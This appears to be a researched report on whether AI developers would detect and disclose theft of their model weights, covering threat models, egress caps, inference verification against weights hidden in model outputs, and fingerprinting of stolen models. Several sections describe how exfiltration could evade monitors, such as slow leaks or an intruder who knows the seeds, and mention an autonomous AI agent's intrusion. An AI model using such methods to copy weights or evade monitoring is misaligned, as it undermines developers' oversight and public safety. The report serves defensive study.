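# Would AI companies detect and disclose a theft of their model weights?

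## What a theft of model weights is, and what is known to have happened

### Weights, and where copies of them sit

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known), run computers for months to produce these numbers, then store them in files. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. Stealing weights means copying these files out of the company's systems without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration.

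Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Producing the weights is expensive. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a trained model can process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) for less than half a cent. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into, but might infer it from their structure.

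A company cannot keep its model weights locked away in one place, because it needs them in use. RAND listed five settings that need protection: the clusters that train the model, the research environment where staff adapt it, the servers that run it for the company's own employees, the servers that answer customers, and the machines of outside organisations that run it on their own premises. Cloud companies own many of these machines. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' laptops sometimes hold weights too, though she expected companies to scale this back. Every copy needs protection, because a thief could take a weakly protected one even if the main store is secure.

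Someone who steals model weights takes a copy, so the company still has its weights and the model keeps answering customers. A thief who wants the model rather than a ransom has no reason to contact the company. The theft leaves only indirect traces, such as a log entry showing who read the files, a rise in outgoing traffic or, later, someone else's model that looks suspiciously similar. The company also can't undo the loss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, points out that nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. That point is about models released on purpose, but a thief's private copy is even harder to reach.

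### Unauthorised use, stolen research and distillation

Politicians and journalists often speak of "model theft" when nobody has copied any weights.

Sometimes an intruder uses a model without permission but does not copy its weights. In a trade known as LLMJacking, criminals steal a login or an access token, run the model at the victim's expense and resell the access. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut the intruders off. The intruder loses access when the victim revokes the token. The victim also receives a large bill, whereas copying a file once adds no comparable charge.

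Research secrets, the unpublished methods and know-how for building better models, are a different asset from weights. Laws usually treat them as trade secrets, and RAND calls them algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's study of weights, gives a sense of their value. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Such knowledge is found in code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and Toner notes that a secret may be a single sentence. An employee can take it to a rival without copying a file. There have been confirmed thefts of research secrets. In 2023 an intruder took research information from OpenAI's internal messages. In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, became the first person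 convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential files that largely concerned Google's AI chips. Weights and research secrets overlap a little, because someone who has a model's weights can learn some of the methods behind it.

Distillation causes the most confusion. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains another model on the replies. Companies routinely do this with their own products, as Google does to make its smaller Gemini Flash models. The dispute is over rivals who do it against the provider's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September three US agencies had accused six China-based firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's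 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Distillation is not theft of weights. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, writes that the model remains a black box to the distiller, and that no one breaks in or downloads the file. The distiller gets the kind of answers any account holder could get, and still has to train its own model. Toner, who takes the Chinese campaigns seriously, agrees that distillation cannot deliver a whole model, though it can speed up or replace some stages of development, mainly by supplying training data.

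Distillation could reasonably count as theft of weights. RAND included distillation and "model extraction" among its 38 ways of attacking weights because it set out to cover mimicry of weights as well as copying. Sokhansanj concedes that thousands of coordinated accounts, plus prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions, may extract more than an ordinary customer would see. One US appeals court has let a trade-secret claim over mass scraping of a website go forward, though that case involved a proprietary database. Sokhansanj still thinks a trade-secret claim against distillers would probably fail, and that the false accounts are the better legal target.

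The distinction matters for both detection and disclosure. A distiller's requests pass through the developer's service, which is how Anthropic could count them, but someone who copies the weights may never use that service. The leading American developers have talked freely about distillation, which reflects badly on a foreign competitor. Because a weight theft would reflect badly on their own security, their openness about distillation is poor evidence of how they would handle one.

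### Attackers and stakes

In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whoever happens to be vulnerable. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority, and RAND judged it impossible to achieve at the time. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would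 stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Outsiders can mostly only guess which security level companies have reached. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. This was a personal estimate and is now a year and a half old. If it was roughly right, a typical developer then had decent odds of stopping an ordinary criminal but poor odds of stopping a determined state or a well-placed employee.

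A thief gets the model without needing the team or the time to develop it, or paying to train it. The developer can monitor how customers use its model, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't do this to a thief running a private copy, who can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to deploy their models safely. States have a further motive. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, an adversary who stole weights could erase years of technological lead and intensify the race between rival developers.

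Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, who cannot prepare for misuse of a model they do not know has been stolen. Telling them becomes less useful with time, however. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a company discloses a theft a year late, an equally capable model may already be freely available, and the thief will have had a year to use the stolen one.

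### The public record

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to Bengio and colleagues. This finding excludes leaks, of which RAND had counted one, arguably two, involving leading models of their day by 2024. It also excludes any thefts that haven't become public. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The public record is therefore consistent with there having been no thefts of weights or a few successful state operations.

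No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights since then. The nearest case involves Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Fireworks first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 24 October intruders got in again, through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. On 9 November Fireworks announced that its inquiry into the first breach had found that "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" were affected for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

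Fireworks is therefore a publicly acknowledged case in which intruders reached model weights and perhaps took some. The word "impact" is vague, and the criminals seem mainly to have wanted access tokens to resell. The weights were from customers' partly trained models, which are very different from a frontier developer's flagship model.

Other intrusions in 2026 reached related assets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July attack, carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent, on the platform where developers share models. The agent reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to Toner, hackers stole four terabytes of data in the spring from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. They took no weights, but the amount of data they extracted was about the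 size she gives for a frontier model.

### From a copied file to public knowledge

Before the public hears of a weight theft from the company that suffered it, six things normally have to happen.

1. A computer system records some sign of the copying, such as an unusual read of the weight files or a surge of outgoing data.
2. Someone notices that sign among all the legitimate activity around it.
3. Investigators recognise it as a theft of weights, and not as a misconfigured job, an approved transfer or a lesser intrusion.
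4. They tell managers with the power to act on it.
5. The company tells the authorities.
6. The company, or an authority, tells the public.

A failure at any step stops the sequence. If p₁ is the chance that a system records a sign, and p₂ to p₆ are the chances of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened, then the chance that the public learns by this route is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. If every step had a 90% chance, the public would hear of about 53% of thefts this way; at 80% each, it would hear of about 26%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates, and the real chances surely differ from step to step. A skilled state intelligence service can lower the chances of the early steps by deleting logs or disguising the copying as routine work. The chances of the later steps depend on the company's incentives and the law.

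The detection lag is the time from the start of an intrusion or theft until the victim notices it, and the disclosure lag is the time from then until a given outsider hears about it. Fireworks noticed an intrusion on 6 October and first reported an impact on models 34 days later, so even a company that has noticed a break-in may need weeks to find out what the intruders reached. The disclosure lag differs between outsiders. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, said it heard of the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have reached customer data. The public notice came three days later.

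In one respect, the product understates the public's chance of learning of a theft, because police, another company or a journalist may learn of it before the victim does, or after the victim has decided to keep quiet. Security specialists call it external notification when an outsider tells a victim about its own breach. Outsiders can also tell the public directly, as the New York Times did in 2024 when it reported a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI.

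## Noticing that weights are being copied out

The first two steps towards disclosure are recording a sign of the theft and noticing it, and both depend on what a company measures inside its own systems. Much of this is ordinary security practice, such as recording who opened a file, who logged in and from where, and how much data left the network. Two other measures rely on features of AI models. A company can slow the copying of weights out of its network because they are very large, and it can check a model's answers for data that should not be there because those answers are largely reproducible.

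### File access and credentials

An access log records which account or program read a file, when, and from which machine. It would expose an intruder who reads a complete set of weights from an account that has never needed them, or from a machine outside the clusters that train and serve the model. But programs also read complete sets of weights for good reasons, such as when a server restarts or a researcher begins an experiment. Suppose a company's systems make 10,000 such reads a day and its alarm wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would have to investigate ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, compared with perhaps one theft or none. These numbers are invented, but any alarm on a busy system has this problem.

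A company can cut the false alarms by making human access rare and formal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party control in which an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. A read by a person without a matching approval is then easy to notice.

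The log is much less useful against an employee whose job includes reading the weights, because the theft begins with a read that looks like normal work. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the head of the RAND centre that studied weight security, imagined a chief executive who lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% sure of each. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, and 98% is only an illustration, but it shows how much the number of people with access matters. With ten such employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%.

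Credential monitoring flags unusual account activity, such as a login from a new country or an unfamiliar device, or a sudden gain in privileges. It works best against outsiders with a stolen password or token. It also raises false alarms when employees travel, get new laptops or handle late-night emergencies, and it may miss a thief who uses an account much as its owner would. Even a company with extensive monitoring can miss misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and that the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took weights.

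An intruder with enough control could also alter the records. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for withstanding attacks by the most capable states, calls for tamper-evident logs when a company verifies what its AI chips are running. Later changes to such a log are detectable.

### Decoys, devices and staff

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or server that looks valuable but has no real use. Nobody has a good reason to open a false set of weights, so even a single read deserves investigation. False alarms should be few and come mostly from backup programs, security scanners and curious staff. A decoy is more likely to catch an intruder exploring an unfamiliar network than an insider who knows where the real weights are. Anthropic lists honeypots among its monitoring measures but gives no details, which is sensible because intruders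 could avoid a decoy they knew about.

Monitoring software on laptops and servers records which programs run, and could reveal malware or a large file arriving where it does not belong. Anthropic combines such software with a list of approved programs and blocks all others from running on its devices. The company says only that this blocks "less sophisticated malware". Engineers write and install new programs every day, so strict rules produce many false alarms and requests for exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them as remaining work.

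Companies check staff mainly to identify people who might steal weights, and rarely to detect copying. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels by their access to the most sensitive models. A company makes baseline checks at the lowest level, while at the highest it interviews the employee and their referees, closely monitors their use of restricted systems and requires two people for critical operations. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Vetting can also cast suspicion on many innocent employees, because money trouble and foreign contacts are far more common than espionage.

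Carrying a drive out of the building creates no network traffic. The evidence, if any, is a door record, an empty slot or a discarded disk that never reached the shredder. The SL5 draft therefore requires double-doored entrances that admit one person at a time, and chips that detect tampering and may erase sensitive data in response. Its network limits rule out bulk transfers between secure sites by cable, so these go on encrypted physical media, and a company following the draft would have to account for every drive. Nevo described how a computer's electricity use can reveal its encryption keys. Measuring this from outside leaves even less evidence, because the attacker never appears in an access log. The draft uses shielding to counter such measurements.

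Copies on other companies' machines are even harder to monitor. If an employee of a cloud provider copies a customer's weights from the provider's own hardware, the developer's logs may have no record of it. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and simulated attacks. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the company's published safety policy, points out that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must also cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Even if a contract requires the host to keep logs, the developer depends on the host to read them and to report any theft by its own staff.

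### What an egress limit buys

Most of these blind spots matter less if the thief still has to send the weights over a monitored network. Traffic records show how much data left, when, and to what address. They would reveal a bulk transfer to an unknown destination, though backups and approved moves between data centres can look similar. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the network, which is called an egress limit.

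The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits (ten million bits) per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The table adds other speeds and a model of four terabytes, which is closer to Toner's "several terabytes" for a leading model.

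| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.7 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 37 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1 year |
| 250 kilobits per second | 1 year | 4 years |

The limit has to cover all exits together. If a hundred machines were each allowed ten megabits per second, together they could send a gigabit per second, and the terabyte could again leave in 2.2 hours.

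A bandwidth cap slows a theft, but the company still has to notice the transfer before it finishes. With a limit of ten megabits per second, a team that stops the transfer on day three has lost about a third of the file. If the team first looks after two weeks, the whole file is gone, and many intruders go unnoticed for longer than that. A cap also helps with detection, because a thief who tries to copy the weights quickly will hit the limit. Anthropic says its systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

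If nobody is monitoring a system, a cap on its outgoing data protects the weights only if copying them out would take longer than the model stays valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that a response team can interrupt, and leaks over months or years that may deliver an obsolete model. If closed models are less than a year ahead of freely available ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a one-terabyte model would need a limit of about 250 kilobits per second, at which copying it would take about a year. The SL5 draft calls for this kind of protection, with the cap enforced by hardware so that the weights stay in even if nobody detects the attempt. This works only when the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the system,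 so the draft suggests shrinking the output, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they are sent.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary" and expected its egress limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to take the weights before being detected. Working on the controls had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, knowledge that is itself useful for detection.

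Any cap on outgoing data must leave enough room to serve customers. Rinberg and colleagues note that a provider's data centres often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with the outside world. Sending out 300 gigabytes a day takes an average of 28 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity for weights would have a terabyte in just over three days. Under the SL5 draft, the secure network avoids this problem because it is cut off from the outside entirely and used for development, training and internal work. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a company could keep serving users at all at that level of security.

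Egress limits do almost nothing to protect research secrets. A ten-kilobyte document passes through a ten-megabit-per-second limit in about eight milliseconds, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a glance at a screen can be enough to steal a secret.

### Checking the model's answers

A provider has to let its model's answers out, so it needs a way to tell whether an intruder has hidden weights in them. Rinberg and colleagues propose inference verification, which means recomputing a sample of the answers on a computer the intruder does not control.

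A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it calculates for every token in its vocabulary. The random number generator starts from a known number, the seed, so a second computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should choose almost exactly the same tokens. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random selection of the answers. An intruder who controls the serving computer and wants to send out weight data in the answers has to change some of the tokens, and those changes can show up as mismatches.

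Some mismatches have harmless causes. Chips add numbers in varying order and round them slightly differently, which occasionally changes which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that this could happen at about 2% of positions in their experiments. Their verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is, given ordinary rounding noise, and flags those below a threshold.

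The analysis treats the scheme as a game. The intruder inside the company receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands in for the weights, and writes an answer meant to convey it. If the checker flags the answer, the intruder loses. Otherwise, the intruder wins if an accomplice outside can recover the whole string from the answer. The company's policy is "(α, ε)-secure" if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no intruder wins with probability more than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing the string blindly.

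The number of answers the checker would accept limits what the intruder can send. If *k* tokens would pass at some position, that position can carry log₂ *k* bits of hidden information, so it carries none if only one token would pass. Adding up the bits for each position gives the most the whole answer can carry. For an answer of ℓ tokens, with a threshold that allows τ bits per token, the proof gives ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1)/2ⁿ. The intruder therefore has almost no chance of sending the full string until the accepted answers have room for about as many bits as the string contains. The result holds for any method of hiding data in the answers, so the company doesn't need to guess which one a thief will use.

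To measure how much information a thief could hide in a model's answers, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four openly available models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion weights, the verifier limited the hidden information to under 0.5% of the traffic, slowing a theft by at least 200 times. A thief hiding a one-terabyte model in a terabyte of answers a day would need more than 200 days instead of one.

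The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, as the scoring method suggests, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false flags at 1%, while at 0.01% only one such answer in 20 would contain any. A security team could work with the lower rate, but 1% would produce more alarms than it could handle.

Checking takes fairly little compute. The verifier already has the finished answer, so it can process all the positions in one pass, which chips do about three to five times more efficiently than generating new text. It also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If a share *p* of answers carries hidden data, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including one, even if the company sends many millions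 of answers. For the same chance of including at least 100, the sample must be about 12,460.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The verification server runs honest code, and nobody can use it as another way out.
- Every answer that leaves is in the log, and nobody can alter the log afterwards.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- The intruder cannot choose or bias the seeds.
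- The intruder has no other route, such as a stolen drive or an employee's laptop.

An intruder who controls the serving computers may also be able to attack the logs and the verifier, so the company has to isolate them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest separate hardware, perhaps with almost no network connection, which is practical because answers do not have to be checked as fast as they are sent to customers. They say the method detects theft but does not stop it unless the company withholds answers until they pass the check.

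They left open how to combine flags over many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first token in the worst category. On every model, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of runs of 250 harmless answers. It also missed every run by a simulated intruder who did not know the seeds.

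The replacement keeps a running score that starts at one. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by a number above one if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch, and by a number no greater than one if it does not. It sets these multipliers so that harmless traffic does not raise the score on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and has no advantage has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars, and the same limit applies to the score on harmless traffic, so the monitor raises the alarm at 200. Allowing for another 0.5% risk that the initial measurements of harmless traffic were misleading, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

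On four models, this monitor detected an intruder who didn't know the seeds in all 1,000 simulated runs, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. When the intruder knew the seeds, it detected the faster leaks on two of the models, but almost none within 250 answers on the other two, whose honest answers vary more. The monitor also needs new measurements whenever the serving software or the mix of prompts changes.

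The leaks it missed were very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens. If a token averages four bytes of text, a service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day would take about three years to leak the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that the same rate is fast enough to leak a small secret, such as a password. These results come from small open models in a laboratory. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers, which shows that the company is interested but not that it runs such a system.

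### What developers publish, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's 2025 account describes more than 100 new security controls, including a central log of security events with automated analysis, alerts for unusual activity and continuous monitoring of the network for intruders. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of the company's staff.

According to the account, these measures target criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, meaning employees who have no access to systems that process the weights and cannot request it. The account excludes employees who do have such access and state programmes that specifically target the company. These excluded thieves are the most likely to leave either a normal-looking log entry or none, so the published measures are weakest against the thefts that would be hardest to notice.

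Anthropic's later documents say more about monitoring AI systems than about monitoring the weight files. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports that the company had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its AI agents. This monitoring could catch an agent that tries to copy weights, but not a person who opens the files directly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on weight security and withholds another appendix entirely.

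Thiergart informally estimated that some developers were well behind the others, so one company's account is a poor guide to the rest. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief both contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it, and it does not require their companies to adopt it.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic holds several recognised security certificates, some of which required audits, and outside specialists have reviewed the design of its controls. Certificates like these are evidence that a company has sound procedures, but not that it would notice someone copying out its weights. A few outsiders see more than the public does. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used unpublished evidence from Anthropic to review the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model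 Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic chose what METR saw, and the review was about the model's behaviour.

A more direct test would be for a trusted team to try to take out a harmless file as large as the weights and record whether and when anyone noticed. The SL5 draft calls for exfiltration tests but lets the company decide how often to run them. Anthropic says that specialists simulate attacks on its systems, but its 2025 account gives no detection rate. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh among the field's most important needs. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a firm that sells such assessments. Until companies publish test results or let auditors do so, outsiders can learn which alarms a developer says it has installed, but not how often those alarms would go off during a real theft.

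## Recognising a stolen model or stolen research secrets afterwards

A developer that missed the copying of its weights may still detect the theft later if it finds a model that behaves suspiciously like its own. It then has to work out whether this is a copy, a model trained on its own model's answers, or an unrelated model that happens to be similar. Comparing the files byte by byte would rarely answer this, because a thief can change every number in them and keep most of the model's value. The thief might train the model further (fine-tuning), store its numbers less precisely (quantization) or average them with another model's (merging).

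### Planted phrases and trick questions

A developer can hide a mark in a model before anyone steals it. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The developer can later enter the phrase into a suspect service and check for that response. If the response is ten tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, an unrelated model would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing it by luck, so a match would be close to conclusive. A model distilled from the original's outputs would also be unlikely to produce the response if the distiller never sent the phrase.

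The lack of a match is much weaker evidence, since further training may have erased the response. Researchers have tried to make planted marks harder to find and remove. *iSeal* (2025) ties the mark to a secret key, so a thief cannot trigger it and an impostor cannot claim the model by guessing. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the mark over many ordinary-looking questions, and only the combined answers identify the owner. But all of these marks have to be in the model before the theft.

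A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can still recognise a copy by quirks the model already has. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts from 20 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a program searches for a string of text that makes the protected model switch from its usual answer to one it would otherwise almost never give. Given the same text, a copy should often make the same switch, and an unrelated model rarely should.

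The researchers protected four small open models in turn and tested each against a pool of 19 to 25 models. On average, a randomly chosen copy or derivative outscored a randomly chosen unrelated model 98.6% of the time, but the margin was sometimes small. For Llama 3, derivatives gave the target answer to about nine of the 20 questions and unrelated models to about six.

The method can also detect distillation. When Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 answers from a Mistral model, its score on the Mistral fingerprint rose from 0.31 to 0.88. This helps a developer looking for distillers, but it means a match doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights.

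### A test based on the order of training

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with a false-alarm rate that the developer can calculate exactly. Language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on, so the test checks whether a suspect model's recall follows the order of the developer's training data. Developers normally shuffle that data, so an unrelated model's recall would match the order only by chance.

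The developer takes a random sample of its training texts and measures how probable the suspect model finds each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so it divides each probability by the one that a known unrelated model gives. It then ranks the texts by this ratio and calculates the correlation, *r*, between that ranking and the order in which its own model saw them. For *n* texts, it converts the correlation into

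t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)),

and a standard statistical table gives the probability, or p-value, of a result at least that large if the suspect model is unrelated.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts gives a *t* of about 1, which an unrelated model would reach 16% of the time. A million texts give a *t* of about 10, which an unrelated model would reach less than once in 10²² tries.

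Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, 29 from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. The p-value was around one in 100 million or lower for all but six of them. A developer who used that as the threshold would have missed about 15% of these derivatives and wrongly accused an unrelated model about once in 100 million tests. For Pythia, they tried three versions of the test on each model, which could triple the false-alarm rate. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. A thief could evade the test this way, but would end up with a worse model.

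The signal also survived much further training. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the stretch whose data order was tested, and the p-value was still below one in 10 billion. For another model, which had trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens after the tested stretch, the p-value was below one in 10,000, but this result took 256 million tokens of queries. The test also exposed a labelling error in a model that researchers often use, which had apparently trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

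These models had 1 to 12 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. If a service returns only text, the test can still work by estimating the probabilities from its replies. Convincing a court or a regulator may be harder, because the developer would have to show some of its training records, which companies usually keep secret for commercial and copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of one harmless part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A low p-value shows only that the suspect model depends in some way on the developer's training run, and distillation could in principle produce the same result.

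### Comparing the weights

If the developer can obtain the suspect model's files, it can rule out distillation. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. Random numbers at the start of training determine which unit ends up doing what, and fine-tuning mostly leaves the units where they are. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the paired units are in the same positions. In two models trained separately, the positions match no better than chance.

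A test on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test counts a model distilled from another's answers as independent, because its training started from its own random weights.

A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that compares two sets of weights the thief would have to shuffle in the same way. It again separated the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after they retrained single layers from scratch. However, they have only experimental evidence for its false-alarm rate, not a proof.

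Other methods measure how alike two models are, which can mislead because rival developers train on much of the same text. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 models favoured in response to 250 prompts. Models trained separately on identical data overlapped more (0.48) than models fine-tuned from the same original (0.39). *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with methods that compare models' internal activity. Seven unrelated models had similarity scores of 0.61 to 0.80, although one published method counts models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5. One small Qwen model resembled an unrelated model more than it resembled its own fine-tuned version.

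False matches matter most to a developer that checks many models. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that made no errors on 29 pairs of models, but lists chance matches in large collections as an unsolved risk. If a test wrongly matched one unrelated model in 10,000, a search through a million public models would produce about 100 false matches. Identifying a stolen model is even harder when the developer can only query it through a service. For models that handle images as well as text, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tests based on answers alone did much worse than tests with access to the model's internals.

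### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two best-known leaks of weights came to light without any of these tests, because someone posted the files in public.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers, approving applications case by case. On 3 March, a link to download the files appeared on the message board 4chan, the news site CyberScoop reported. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta did not deny the leak. Boughedda reported for Investing.com that a Meta spokesperson said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still aimed to share models with researchers.

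In late January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan. It did so well in users' tests that they began to guess its origin. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that some suspected the French company Mistral of leaking it on purpose. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the files were a watermarked copy of an old model. A different watermark for each customer would have shown whose copy had leaked, but Mensch did not explain how Mistral had traced it. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* also reported that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later found an overwhelming match between Miqu and Llama 2, which confirmed what Mensch had already said.

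In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders, and the leaker wanted other people to have them. Both companies responded within days, but strangers were already running the models by then, so the companies had little to gain from staying silent. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a company would discover a theft that the thief kept secret, or of whether it would admit to one.

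### When the thief keeps the model private

Every test described so far requires access to the suspect model's answers or its files. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own computers, for its own staff, does not expose either to outsiders.

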